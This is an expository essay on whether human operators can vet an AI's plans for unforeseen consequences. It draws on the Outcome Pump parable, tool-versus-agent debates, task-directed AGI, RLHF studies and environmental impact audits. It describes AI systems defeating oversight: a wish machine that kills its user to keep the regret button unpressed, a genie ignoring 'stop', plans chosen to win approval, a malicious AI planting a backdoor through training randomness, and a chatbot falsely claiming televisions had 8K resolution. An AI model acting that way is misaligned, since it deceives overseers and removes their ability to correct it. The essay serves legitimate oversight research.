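# Whether human operators can vet an AI's plan for consequences they never anticipated

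## From safe wishes to plans an operator can check

In the design of advanced AI, vetting means examining an AI's proposed plan and its expected consequences, in order to approve or refuse the plan before the AI carries it out. The person or team who sets the task and can refuse the plan is called the operator, or the reviewer during the check. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting times, and the AI proposes turning away the patients who take longest to treat. Nobody at the hospital had thought to forbid that, but anyone who read the plan would refuse it, and the hospital would lose only the time spent reading.

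A task specifies a few criteria, such as shorter waits. People judge results by many more, including some that few of them could list on request. Writers on the subject call all of these criteria together full human values. If an operator can refuse bad plans, the AI may not need to contain full human values, because the operator applies them when deciding whether to approve a plan. This depends on how well the operator handles unanticipated consequences, which are results of a plan that the operator had not thought of when setting the task. Many of these are side effects, changes to the world that are not part of the task.

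The proposal took shape as a reply to a pessimistic argument about wishes.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), imagined a device that grants wishes without having a mind. The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads.

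The user can also assign each outcome its own reset probability, using a "future function". If an outcome has ordinary probability p and reset probability r, its final probability is proportional to p(1 − r). A fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails therefore lands tails at odds of 99 to 1. With a machine that dispenses money, the user can make the reset probability fall as the sum rises, and so get a large payout without knowing the largest one possible. The pump breaks down if the outcome is too improbable. Otherwise, it produces outcomes with low reset probabilities by any route that physics allows.

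In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their elderly mother is inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother's body with a photograph and the scanners, then makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre.

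The user could keep patching the wish, but each patch would add one more judgement that they would have made on seeing the result, until the wish became a table of verdicts on every possible course of events. For example, if the user ruled out futures in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume, the mother could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky illustrates how long the table would be. The user wants the mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatised. They would accept the family dog's death to save her, though with regret. They would also have to decide whether to accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

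The pump has a safety feature, the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function makes a reset almost certain if the user presses the button, so the pump should avoid futures that would upset the user enough to press it. In the story, the user has barely begun to reach for the button when a flaming beam drops from the sky and crushes them. The function penalised pressing the button, and killing the user prevented that. Any scheme that relies on a human veto could fail in the same way, because the machine's choices also affect the person with the veto.

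According to Yudkowsky, the wish looked safe because people do not even consider plans they would find abhorrent. He compares them to some early biologists, who expected selection for small subpopulations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the animals cannibalized others, especially immature females. One case is little evidence of how often people overlook such solutions, but it is a real example of trained scientists missing one.

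Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He exempts genies too weak to do much harm, and genies that share all of the wisher's criteria of judgement, to whom one could say "do what I should wish for". In a note added in May 2024, he objected to readers who took the essay to claim that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the example contains no AI. The point concerns how complex human values are, and therefore how much one would have to get an AI to want. What this implies for modern AI remains in dispute.

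The argument applies when someone fixes a goal in advance and hands it to a powerful optimiser that acts without showing its plan, and in that case it is persuasive. The user in the story learns about the gas main only when it explodes. If the pump had first shown the explosion on a screen and waited for approval, the user would have refused.

### A planner that only reports

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction while discussing the Singularity Institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, 2011). Tallinn had referred him to Yudkowsky's essay, and Karnofsky answered that its analysis applied well to an AI built to bring about an outcome, but that the AI he had in mind would only report. His example was Google Maps. The user names a destination, and the program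 returns a route and a map but does not drive the car. The user can then insist on a particular road or change the destination.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) publicly objected that the institute appeared to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes each as a pair of instructions. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action. The tool instead summarises for the user what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. If more data would help, the tool can set out how and why to collect them, leaving the decision to people.

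Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to deceive anyone, because the tool had no instruction to maximise anything through the summary. He did expect errors, such as the tool misreading a question and putting the wrong option first. A commenter on the 2012 post doubted that the comparison with maps would hold for a far more capable planner. The commenter thought driving directions were probably harmless, but that most of the benefit of such a planner would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding why.

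Tallinn had raised two further difficulties in the emails. First, he asked what guarantees that the work of answering a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation), has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought this worry was reasonable only for someone who already suspected the system was unsafe, since he pictured a program that processed fixed data on its existing hardware. If Tallinn's worry is sound, vetting doesn't address it, because a reviewer examines the finished plan and doesn't control the process that produced it.

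The other difficulty was that little separates a tool from an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly query the predictor and carry out each answer. Tallinn's example was a loop that queries the predictor for packets that, if sent over the internet, would reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension was probably, though not definitely, trivial to build. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous in greedy or malicious hands. His case for its safety assumes a well-intentioned operator who leaves the last instruction as "report".

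### Previews and bounded tasks

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, included the check in a more general scheme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for another; and sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of broad and possibly long-range aims. He suggested that a genie might show its user a prediction of the most important likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before going ahead. He added that a sovereign could do the same, a point also recorded in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading group's notes on the chapter. Designers could therefore add a preview to very different machines, not only to genies.

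Bostrom thought much less of a "stop" or "undo" command. It would work when something had gone wrong in a benign way, but a genie that had adopted its earlier order as a final goal would ignore the new command. Confirmation in advance at least lets the operator refuse before the genie acts, though it still relies on the genie to wait for the answer and accept it.

Between 2015 and 2016, the online reference site Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, made these ideas more precise. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines the term as a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. Each order takes a bounded amount of effort and resources to fulfil, and further effort does not make the result count as better. Painting one car pink is such a task. An open-ended version of it might lead the AI to cover as much of the universe as possible in pink cars.

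Arbital gives several reasons why this might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. The AI can consult its user before and during the task, provided that it notices when something is ambiguous. Its designers can limit its abilities to what its tasks require. And describing "cure cancer" well enough to rule out outcomes where the patients die is difficult, but it may be simpler than describing everything that people value. The page estimates only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that a machine that follows orders is a constant temptation to whoever gives them.

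Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* sets out what a check would have to achieve. People must give the AI enough examples, instructions and answers to its questions that three things hold:

For an operator to be able to check an AI's plan, the AI must be able to identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task and generate an acceptable plan for reaching one of those outcomes without bad side effects. The user must then be able to verify, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

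Clause (c) adds vetting to the requirements in the other two clauses. Arbital's definition also requires the AI to have enough information about human values to form some idea of which worlds the user would accept after the task. Karnofsky required less, since his tool needed only to understand the request and forecast the results.

How much a reviewer must do depends on how much the AI already knows about what people want. At the lowest level of Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, the AI does not understand human intentions at all, and people must vet each potential impact of a task separately. An operator who asks such an AI to cure cancer may have to veto a plan that removes the tumour and kills the patient. One level up, the AI has a background understanding of some human goals, or of which parts of the world people consider especially significant.

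In comments on the task-directed AGI page, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why an AI that understands people well enough would need to ask them at all. He proposed a machine that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts the person's answer and acts on it. He argued that this machine would be about as safe as one that always asked, as long as its predictions were good. It would also require far less human effort, because under the original design people must take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. If they need AI advice to decide well, the systems advising them also need human decisions, so the human effort could grow exponentially.

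Yudkowsky (2015), in *My weak claim is that the...*, accepted the comparison only "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, a person who has answered ninety-nine questions may answer the hundredth differently from a person who has seen none of them because the machine only simulated the exchange. Elsewhere in the discussion he described ten barrels whose contents the person can see and the AI cannot. Nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, so "red" is a reasonable prediction from the earlier answers, but the person can see that it is wrong. Earlier approvals are likely to be a similarly poor guide to what an operator would say about unanticipated consequences. That is a good reason to ask the operator, although it does not answer Christiano's point about cost.

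In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave a probability above one half that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie that avoids unnecessary effects and reports large ones for checking. This approach, now usually called low-impact planning, tries to avoid any big changes to the world without first deciding which changes are bad. His figure is a considered guess not based on an experiment, but it comes from the person who had argued that no wish is safe.

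### The steps of vetting

Karnofsky wrote his tool out as a short program in an email to Tallinn of 18 May 2011. In simplified notation it runs as follows:

```
score = interpret(request)
best = none
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) > highest score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line stands for a function that interprets the speaker's wishes about as well as a human listener would. The prediction function makes forecasts from data by reasoning as people do, but on faster hardware and with more data than any person could process. The last line, the report, breaks the chosen action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on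 'Tool AI'* (2012) listed four parts that still needed explaining, including the report.

The program stops at the report, and a person does the rest. That gives six steps, each of which can fail.

1. Interpret the task. The AI may settle on a score that omits something the operator cares about, as distance from the building's centre omits survival.
2. Search for plans. No real planner can try every action, so its shortcuts may pass over the good plans and turn up one that exploits a gap in the score.
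3. Predict outcomes. The AI's model of the world may be wrong about what a plan would cause, especially if the plan resembles nothing in its data.
4. Report. The AI must condense a very large forecast into something a person can read, and may leave out the one detail that would have led to a refusal.
5. Judge. The reviewer may not follow how the plan works, or may follow it and still miss the harm.
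6. Approve. The operator may say yes out of habit, or because the AI selected the plan for its likelihood of getting a yes.

The burning building shows which of these failures a reviewer can readily correct. Suppose the AI makes the pump's mistake and scores plans by the mother's distance from the centre. The search finds the gas main, and the prediction function correctly forecasts an explosion and her death. If the report includes that forecast, the operator refuses the plan and rewords the request, and the bad score has only delayed the rescue by a few seconds. But if the forecast omits the explosion, or the report includes only the prediction that she will be well clear of the building within a minute, the plan looks like a rescue and the operator has no other information to judge it by. The operator then gives a false approval, accepting a plan they would have refused had they understood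 its consequences.

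## Recognizing a bad outcome and ruling it out in advance

An operator who would refuse the gas explosion if it were described to them may never have thought to forbid it. Forbidding bad outcomes in advance is harder than judging a single described outcome, because it requires a rule that gives the right answer for every outcome a planner might find, including those nobody has imagined.

A veto works if a person who has read a full description of the proposed outcome judges that one outcome correctly. A rule written beforehand works only if it gives the same verdict that the person would give, after reading such a description, on every outcome where the planner's search might end. Because the planner looks for high scores, a rule that matches the person's judgment on all but a handful of outcomes can still fail if one of that handful scores best.

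### Patches against a veto

Yudkowsky follows the repairs to the Outcome Pump wish for several rounds, and each leaves another disaster open.

| The wish so far | An outcome it still allows |
|---|---|
| Get her far from the building's centre | The gas main explodes and throws her clear |
| The same, without scattering the building's materials | She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck |
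| Get her outside the building's boundaries, without an explosion | The walls crumble, so the building no longer has boundaries |
| The same, without crumbling the walls | A rescue worker carries out her body after the fire |

An operator who could see each outcome beforehand would refuse all four without writing any rules, because in every row the mother is dead or still in danger. The user objects to her death, but each patch forbids only the event that led to it. Many other events could also kill her, so the user has to keep adding patches.

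A more careful user would require that she survive instead of forbidding particular events. That would rule out most of the cases in the table, but it would still permit a wormhole that drops her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. Yudkowsky agrees that the list of requirements is finite, because a brain is finite and some finite description covers every judgement its owner would make. But nobody can tell in advance which part of that description a particular plan will depend on. He compares the task to writing a chess program by storing a move for every possible position, when a human player only has to look at the position on the board.

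Vetoing four plans uses up time while the building burns, and the fifth may be no better. People also don't know how to judge some outcomes. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be worth saving only the mother's head if a cryonics team, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them later, were waiting outside. Many people have no settled answer, and a fuller description wouldn't give them one. Such questions rarely arise over hospital waiting times, but they may become common if an AI proposes things no society has tried.

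### Three tasks within one check

Reviewing a plan can mean confirming that it meets the goal, that a named consequence is bad, or that the plan has no bad consequences. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose an AI proposes to save the mother by sending the nearest fire crew, which can reach her in four minutes. In the forecast, she ends up outside, alive and unhurt, so the operator can confirm that the plan meets the goal. If someone mentions that the crew was on its way to a burning nursing home, the operator can tell immediately that diverting it would be terrible. But if nobody mentions the nursing home, the operator has to discover it by asking where the crew was going, as well as how the plan would affect traffic, the water supply, the neighbours and anything else it could touch.

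One bad consequence is enough reason to reject a plan, but a reviewer should approve it only if every consequence is acceptable. Being good at judging consequences doesn't help a reviewer list them, so someone who would correctly judge any consequence pointed out to them could still approve a disastrous plan. Even judging every item on a complete list might not be enough, because consequences that are harmless separately can be harmful together, like two medicines that a patient can safely take only on different days.

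Suppose a plan has 1,000 consequences, one of which is terrible, and the reviewer has time to examine fifty. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of examining the terrible one, however good she is at recognizing bad outcomes. An experienced reviewer would do better because she knows where similar plans have gone wrong, but her experience would probably help least with consequences nobody anticipated.

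Computer scientists have proved something similar about programs. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking statements that someone supplies, such as that a certain variable never falls below zero. They prove a precise version of the common belief that finding is harder than checking. They also prove a form of Rice's theorem for both tasks, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do, even when someone supplies the statement to check. The parallel with plans is loose, and the reviewer of a plan is worse off, because a program has an exact definition and a plan unfolds in a world that nobody has fully described.

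### Problems with answers that are easy to check

People who trust review often point to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find the two primes whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes the same problem with two 1,000-digit primes, where checking the answer takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible. Internet security depends on this difference. Factoring belongs to a class of problems called NP, in which every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

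Checking a plan differs from checking the answer to a factoring problem, because the factoring problem specifies everything a right answer has to do. An answer such as 89 has no side effects to check. A plan can do exactly what its task required and still cause harm that the task description didn't cover.

How easy a check is also depends on the claim being checked. Suppose a driver wants a round trip through forty towns that is shorter than 500 km. One such route is enough to prove that the trip is possible, since anyone can add up the distances. But no single route can prove that every other route is at least 500 km long, and there are far too many routes to try them all. The claim that a plan has no bad consequences is of the same kind as the claim that no such route exists.

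A short argument can sometimes cover every case at once. If each of the forty towns is at least 13 km from its nearest neighbour, a round trip through all of them has at least forty legs of at least 13 km, so it must be at least 520 km long. A reviewer could use a similar argument on a plan whose effects stayed within known limits. But those limits seem hard to identify for a plan to reorganise a hospital, and even harder for a plan to reorganise a country.

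In a 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a case close to this ideal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the more optimistic of the two, asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem would somehow save the world, there would be a plausible, though not certain, way to build an AI to supply it, because a fairly shallow system might find the proof through wide memory and deep search. The case also suits checking because a computer can confirm every step of such a proof, though this doesn't show what people will then do with the theorem. Yudkowsky thought that tiny self-replicating machines released into the open world would need far more alignment work, because they would have to cope with many complicated details.

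### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a much broader case for review in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he called "a very general principle." His examples included NP problems, spectators who can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, shoppers who can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers who judge their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people concentrated on judging the results.

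His figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet reviewing committees agreed with each other on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept the papers rated highly enough for a talk. This is evidence that short reviews measure something real about a paper, but committees can agree without being accurate. Two committees that each rejected three papers in four at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers were also deciding whether a paper deserved a place at the conference, which is much easier than confirming that it contains no error.

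Leike also argued that if people couldn't judge alignment research, the field would be in trouble even without AI. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to try to make research easy to judge, but it doesn't show that research is already easy to judge.

Leike's exceptions bear more closely on vetting than his examples do. Nutritional supplements often contain contaminants or less of the active ingredient than the label claims, and buyers can't tell without expensive laboratory equipment. Deliberate deception can also make evaluation much harder. For instance, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it in the code. Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is without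 feedback from the real world. If reviewers fear that a piece of code contains a trojan, they can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. An operator vetting a plan usually lacks this feedback too, because nobody has carried the plan out yet.

Leike later stated the principle more narrowly. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that it holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about", still including alignment research. A later talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, adds that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

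Critics object that the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one looks general only because people think of problems that are easy to check. Their counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will halt.

Defenders answer that a reviewer doesn't have to deal with every possible program. She can accept only programs that clearly halt or come with a proof that they do, and reject the rest. This is a good answer for vetting, where the operator is always free to refuse, although she will reject good plans that she can't follow. It also works only if she knows when she has failed to understand something, because a program can seem to clearly halt when its author has hidden a trap in it.

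Defenders also point out that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone identifies it, and that other AI systems could do the identifying. Critics reply that fixing flaws one by one doesn't show that none remain. They add that the lack of well-known examples of undetectable flaws is weak evidence that none exist, because people wouldn't have detected them. Both sides are largely right, because the defenders' examples mostly involve confirming a specific flaw, while the critics' examples involve confirming that there are no flaws at all.

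How much assurance an operator needs remains in dispute. A company that hires a contractor can manage with a reasonable chance of catching bad work, because it can usually repair the damage and hire someone else. An operator who approves an irreversible plan can't rely on repairing the damage afterward, and a single missed fault may cause a disaster.

### Training a backflip by recognition

An early experiment shows that human recognition can guide training when a specification is hard to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. They taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips.

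During training, the system repeatedly showed a person two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network called the reward predictor then learned to assign rewards that would explain the choices. If the two clips had total predicted rewards of a and b, the predicted probability that the person preferred the first was eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so a clip whose total was 2 points higher had a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. The robot practised whatever raised its predicted reward, which produced new clips for the person to compare.

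After 900 comparisons, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The comparisons took less than an hour in total, or under four seconds each on average. Members of the research team gave the feedback for the backflip, but outside contractors gave it for most of the standard robot tasks, working from descriptions of one or two sentences. About 700 comparisons were enough on those standard tasks to come close to ordinary training with the true reward.

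DeepMind (2017), which ran the project with OpenAI, stressed that the person no longer had to specify a goal in advance, and that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a reward function the team spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, though a much less elegant one than the backflip learned from human feedback.

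The backflip was a good case for recognition because a two-second clip showed everything that mattered about it, and a bad flip in a simulator hurt nobody. In the Atari game Qbert, by contrast, the system trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

The researchers also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. For this test a computer made the comparisons from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. The comparisons were correct for the system's early behaviour but didn't cover what it did later. By collecting them only once, the researchers had in effect turned them into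 a specification.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. But a person who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

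The main setting was an online shop. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and a shopper who couldn't see the features had to ask about them. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a simulator showed whether the purchase had met the shopper's needs. During training, a language model played the shopper and gave the ratings for both versions. Real people only tested the finished chatbots.

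That test involved 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, then questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase decision. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so the best possible score was 1.

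| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and the quality of the decision. Participants easily recognised a bad purchase once they learned a single fact about the product, and that chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point.

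Participants did not know whether the product met the requirement. Confirming that the goal is met should be the easiest of the three tasks, but they failed at it because their information came from the chatbot recommending the product. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbots were small models (Llama-3-8B in the human test), so the figures are better evidence about the training method than about how current systems behave.

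The simulator didn't need to be especially accurate. In a separate test without human participants, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored an average of −0.71. Using a large model as the simulator raised the score to 0.18, and using the chatbot's own much smaller model still raised it to 0.12. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the separation between advice and forecast. The simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for making the options sound better than they are. This suggests, though the study didn't test it, that an operator should get the forecast of a plan's results from a process that isn't rewarded for the operator's approval.

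Liang and colleagues also worked out how far ahead a simulation has to run. They assume that each step into the future multiplies the weight of an outcome by a discount factor γ below 1. If the evaluator sees N steps, a comparison between two ways of behaving can be wrong by at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest difference possible between them. With γ at 0.99, the possible error is about 36% of that difference after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. This result is reassuring partly because the formula gives almost no weight to a disaster at step 600, however bad it would be for the people who live through it.

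The bound covers only what the simulation leaves out by stopping early, not consequences it never represented. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period, which their shop did not require. A television that had 8K resolution and later caught fire would have counted as a good purchase unless someone had thought to simulate the fire.

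## How well people foresee consequences when they review policies and projects

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate actions have results that nobody expected. He gave five causes: ignorance, error, an overriding interest in the immediate result, basic values, and predictions that change the thing they predict. Large public projects illustrate most of these. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write down the environmental consequences they expect from a major project before deciding on it. In the first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 of these environmental impact statements, and a few researchers later checked what had happened.

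In Paul Culhane's audit, published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the clearest case of ignorance is a dredging project in Tacoma Harbour that stirred toxic substances back into the water. The agency had not predicted this, and the danger became known only when later studies showed that the harbour's sediments were toxic.

Error means misjudging things people could have known. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened a channel near Boston, expecting deeper tankers to bring in the same tonnage in fewer trips. But the power station that was the main customer for deep tankers closed at about the time the work finished. Arrivals of ships drawing thirty feet or more fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25.

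People may also want a result so badly that they don't consider its other effects. In 1853, the US Congress gave Jefferson Davis, the Secretary of War, ten months to find a railroad route to the Pacific across more than a million square miles. Davis compared routes by their gradients, tunnels, fuel, snow and cost. Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel point out in the same volume that the survey reports never mentioned that the railroad might nearly wipe out the continent's most important wildlife species, by which they evidently mean the bison. Ignorance surely contributed to this omission too, since the surveyors had no decent maps.

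Basic values can stop people from asking about consequences. Hospital staff who treat patients strictly in order of arrival, because they consider that fair, may never ask which patients die while waiting.

Merton's last cause is unusual because the prediction itself alters events. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, describe 53 wind farms proposed near the Strait of Gibraltar. Planners rejected 33 of them, largely because of the expected danger to birds, so nobody will know how many birds those 33 would have killed. Any reviewer who refuses a plan creates the same problem, because no one can observe afterward whether the refusal prevented a disaster.

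### Checking predictions against events

Culhane drew 150 impact statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 to follow up. These covered dams, highways, public lands, housing and energy projects. His team counted 1,105 forecasts in the 29 statements and looked for evidence on 239 impacts. They also held 120 interviews, partly to find significant effects that the agencies had not anticipated.

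| How the impact compared with the forecast | Number of impacts |
|---|---|
| Close to the forecast | 65 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| Less than forecast | 25 |
| No clear effect, although the agency forecast one | 18 |
| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 |
| Greater than forecast | 10 |
| Unanticipated or badly understated | 8 |
| Other | 34 |

Only 15 forecasts were plainly wrong, but many of the others were too vague to be proved wrong. For a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, officials forecast that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils and had once held almost 600, so the forecast would have held whether enrolment fell or nearly doubled. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts gave figures for the expected impact, and only one gave a numerical probability. Culhane concluded that about a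 third of the forecasts were tolerably accurate.

A later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), examined 865 predictions from 28 projects, of which 488 could be checked. It judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the predictions that could be checked but only 44% of the total. Missing data and vague wording were among the main reasons the rest couldn't be checked.

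*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) covers only predictions precise enough to test. Their accuracy, measured by how close the predicted quantities came to the actual ones, averaged 44%, which isn't comparable with the British percentages. It averaged 53% where the impact was as severe as predicted or milder, but 33% where it was worse. A reviewer relying on these predictions would therefore have been furthest off, on average, when the harm exceeded what she had agreed to.

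The American and British audits found few consequences that nobody had predicted. Culhane's team found three, two of them minor and beneficial, along with five that agencies had badly understated. The British researchers found six. Nine unpredicted consequences in 57 projects is encouraging, and probably reflects how much agencies already knew about dams and roads. But nine is a minimum, because auditors can easily check a prediction but find an unpredicted effect only if someone noticed it and connected it with the project. Culhane's team counted one of its three only because someone later tested the mud in Tacoma Harbour.

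Audits of regulation also can't reveal a cost that nobody thought to estimate, only that an estimate was too high or too low. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared estimates of what regulations would cost with estimates made after the rules took effect.

The Spanish wind farms show that careful study of a known danger can also fail. Before construction, observers spent more than 7,000 hours counting birds at the 53 sites. On average, about 12 birds an hour flew at blade height at the sites planners approved, compared with about 23 at the sites they rejected. After the 20 approved wind farms opened, searchers checked around every turbine each day and found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures. Ferrer and colleagues found no relationship between a wind farm's predicted risk and the number of birds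 it killed. For vultures and kestrels, they found only a weak relationship between the number of birds crossing a site and the number killed there.

Collisions depend on the surroundings of each turbine, but the assessors had studied each wind farm as a whole and assumed that collisions would rise in proportion to the number of birds in the air. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that developers built only on the less risky sites, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The rejected sites may well have been worse, but among the wind farms that planners approved, the risk scores barely predicted which would kill the most birds.

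### Missing branches and hindsight

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and divides it into possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of why a car might not start, and people barely noticed when whole branches were missing.

Suppose a diagram of the causes of a failure includes a box for "all other problems", and someone removes a branch that accounts for 30% of failures. The share assigned to that box should then rise by 30 percentage points. A reader who leaves it almost unchanged is assuming that the diagram shows nearly all the causes. Someone reading an impact statement could easily make the same mistake. Culhane counted 188 types of impact in his 29 statements, and a document that discusses noise, soil erosion and archaeology at length may seem complete even if it omits the one effect that matters.

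After a disaster, the possibility that reviewers missed seems obvious. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was and how likely they would have been to predict it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias leads people to mistake recognizing a harm that has already happened for being able to foresee it.

In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development assessed a plan to build houses in Virginia just north of a firing range, and wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range." In April 1983, a group of military police hit several of the houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets. The department had considered this danger and dismissed it, so its staff needed to ask what evidence supported their claim, and telling them to be more imaginative would not have helped.

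Hindsight bias also makes it hard to learn from such cases. If reviewers believe a missed consequence was obvious, they are likely to blame the people who missed it and trust themselves to do better. Writing down forecasts and the reasons for an approval before the outcome is known offers some protection, because nobody can quietly improve them afterward.

### Ways of catching more

In a premortem, a planning exercise associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Because they are told the plan failed, they don't have to argue about whether it could. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied this change of perspective in *Back to the Future* (1989), which examines how people explain events they imagine in the past or the future. A useful test of such an exercise for vetting would check whether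 people name the problem that later occurs, not just whether they give more reasons or more detailed ones.

The audit cases suggest where a premortem might help. If someone had told the Corps' economists to assume that no additional deep tankers would come to the Boston channel, they would probably have looked at who was ordering the oil and found that they were relying heavily on one power station. The exercise could also have made the housing officials explain how a bullet might reach the houses. It seems less likely to have helped at Tacoma Harbour, unless someone's guess had led the agency to test the sediment.

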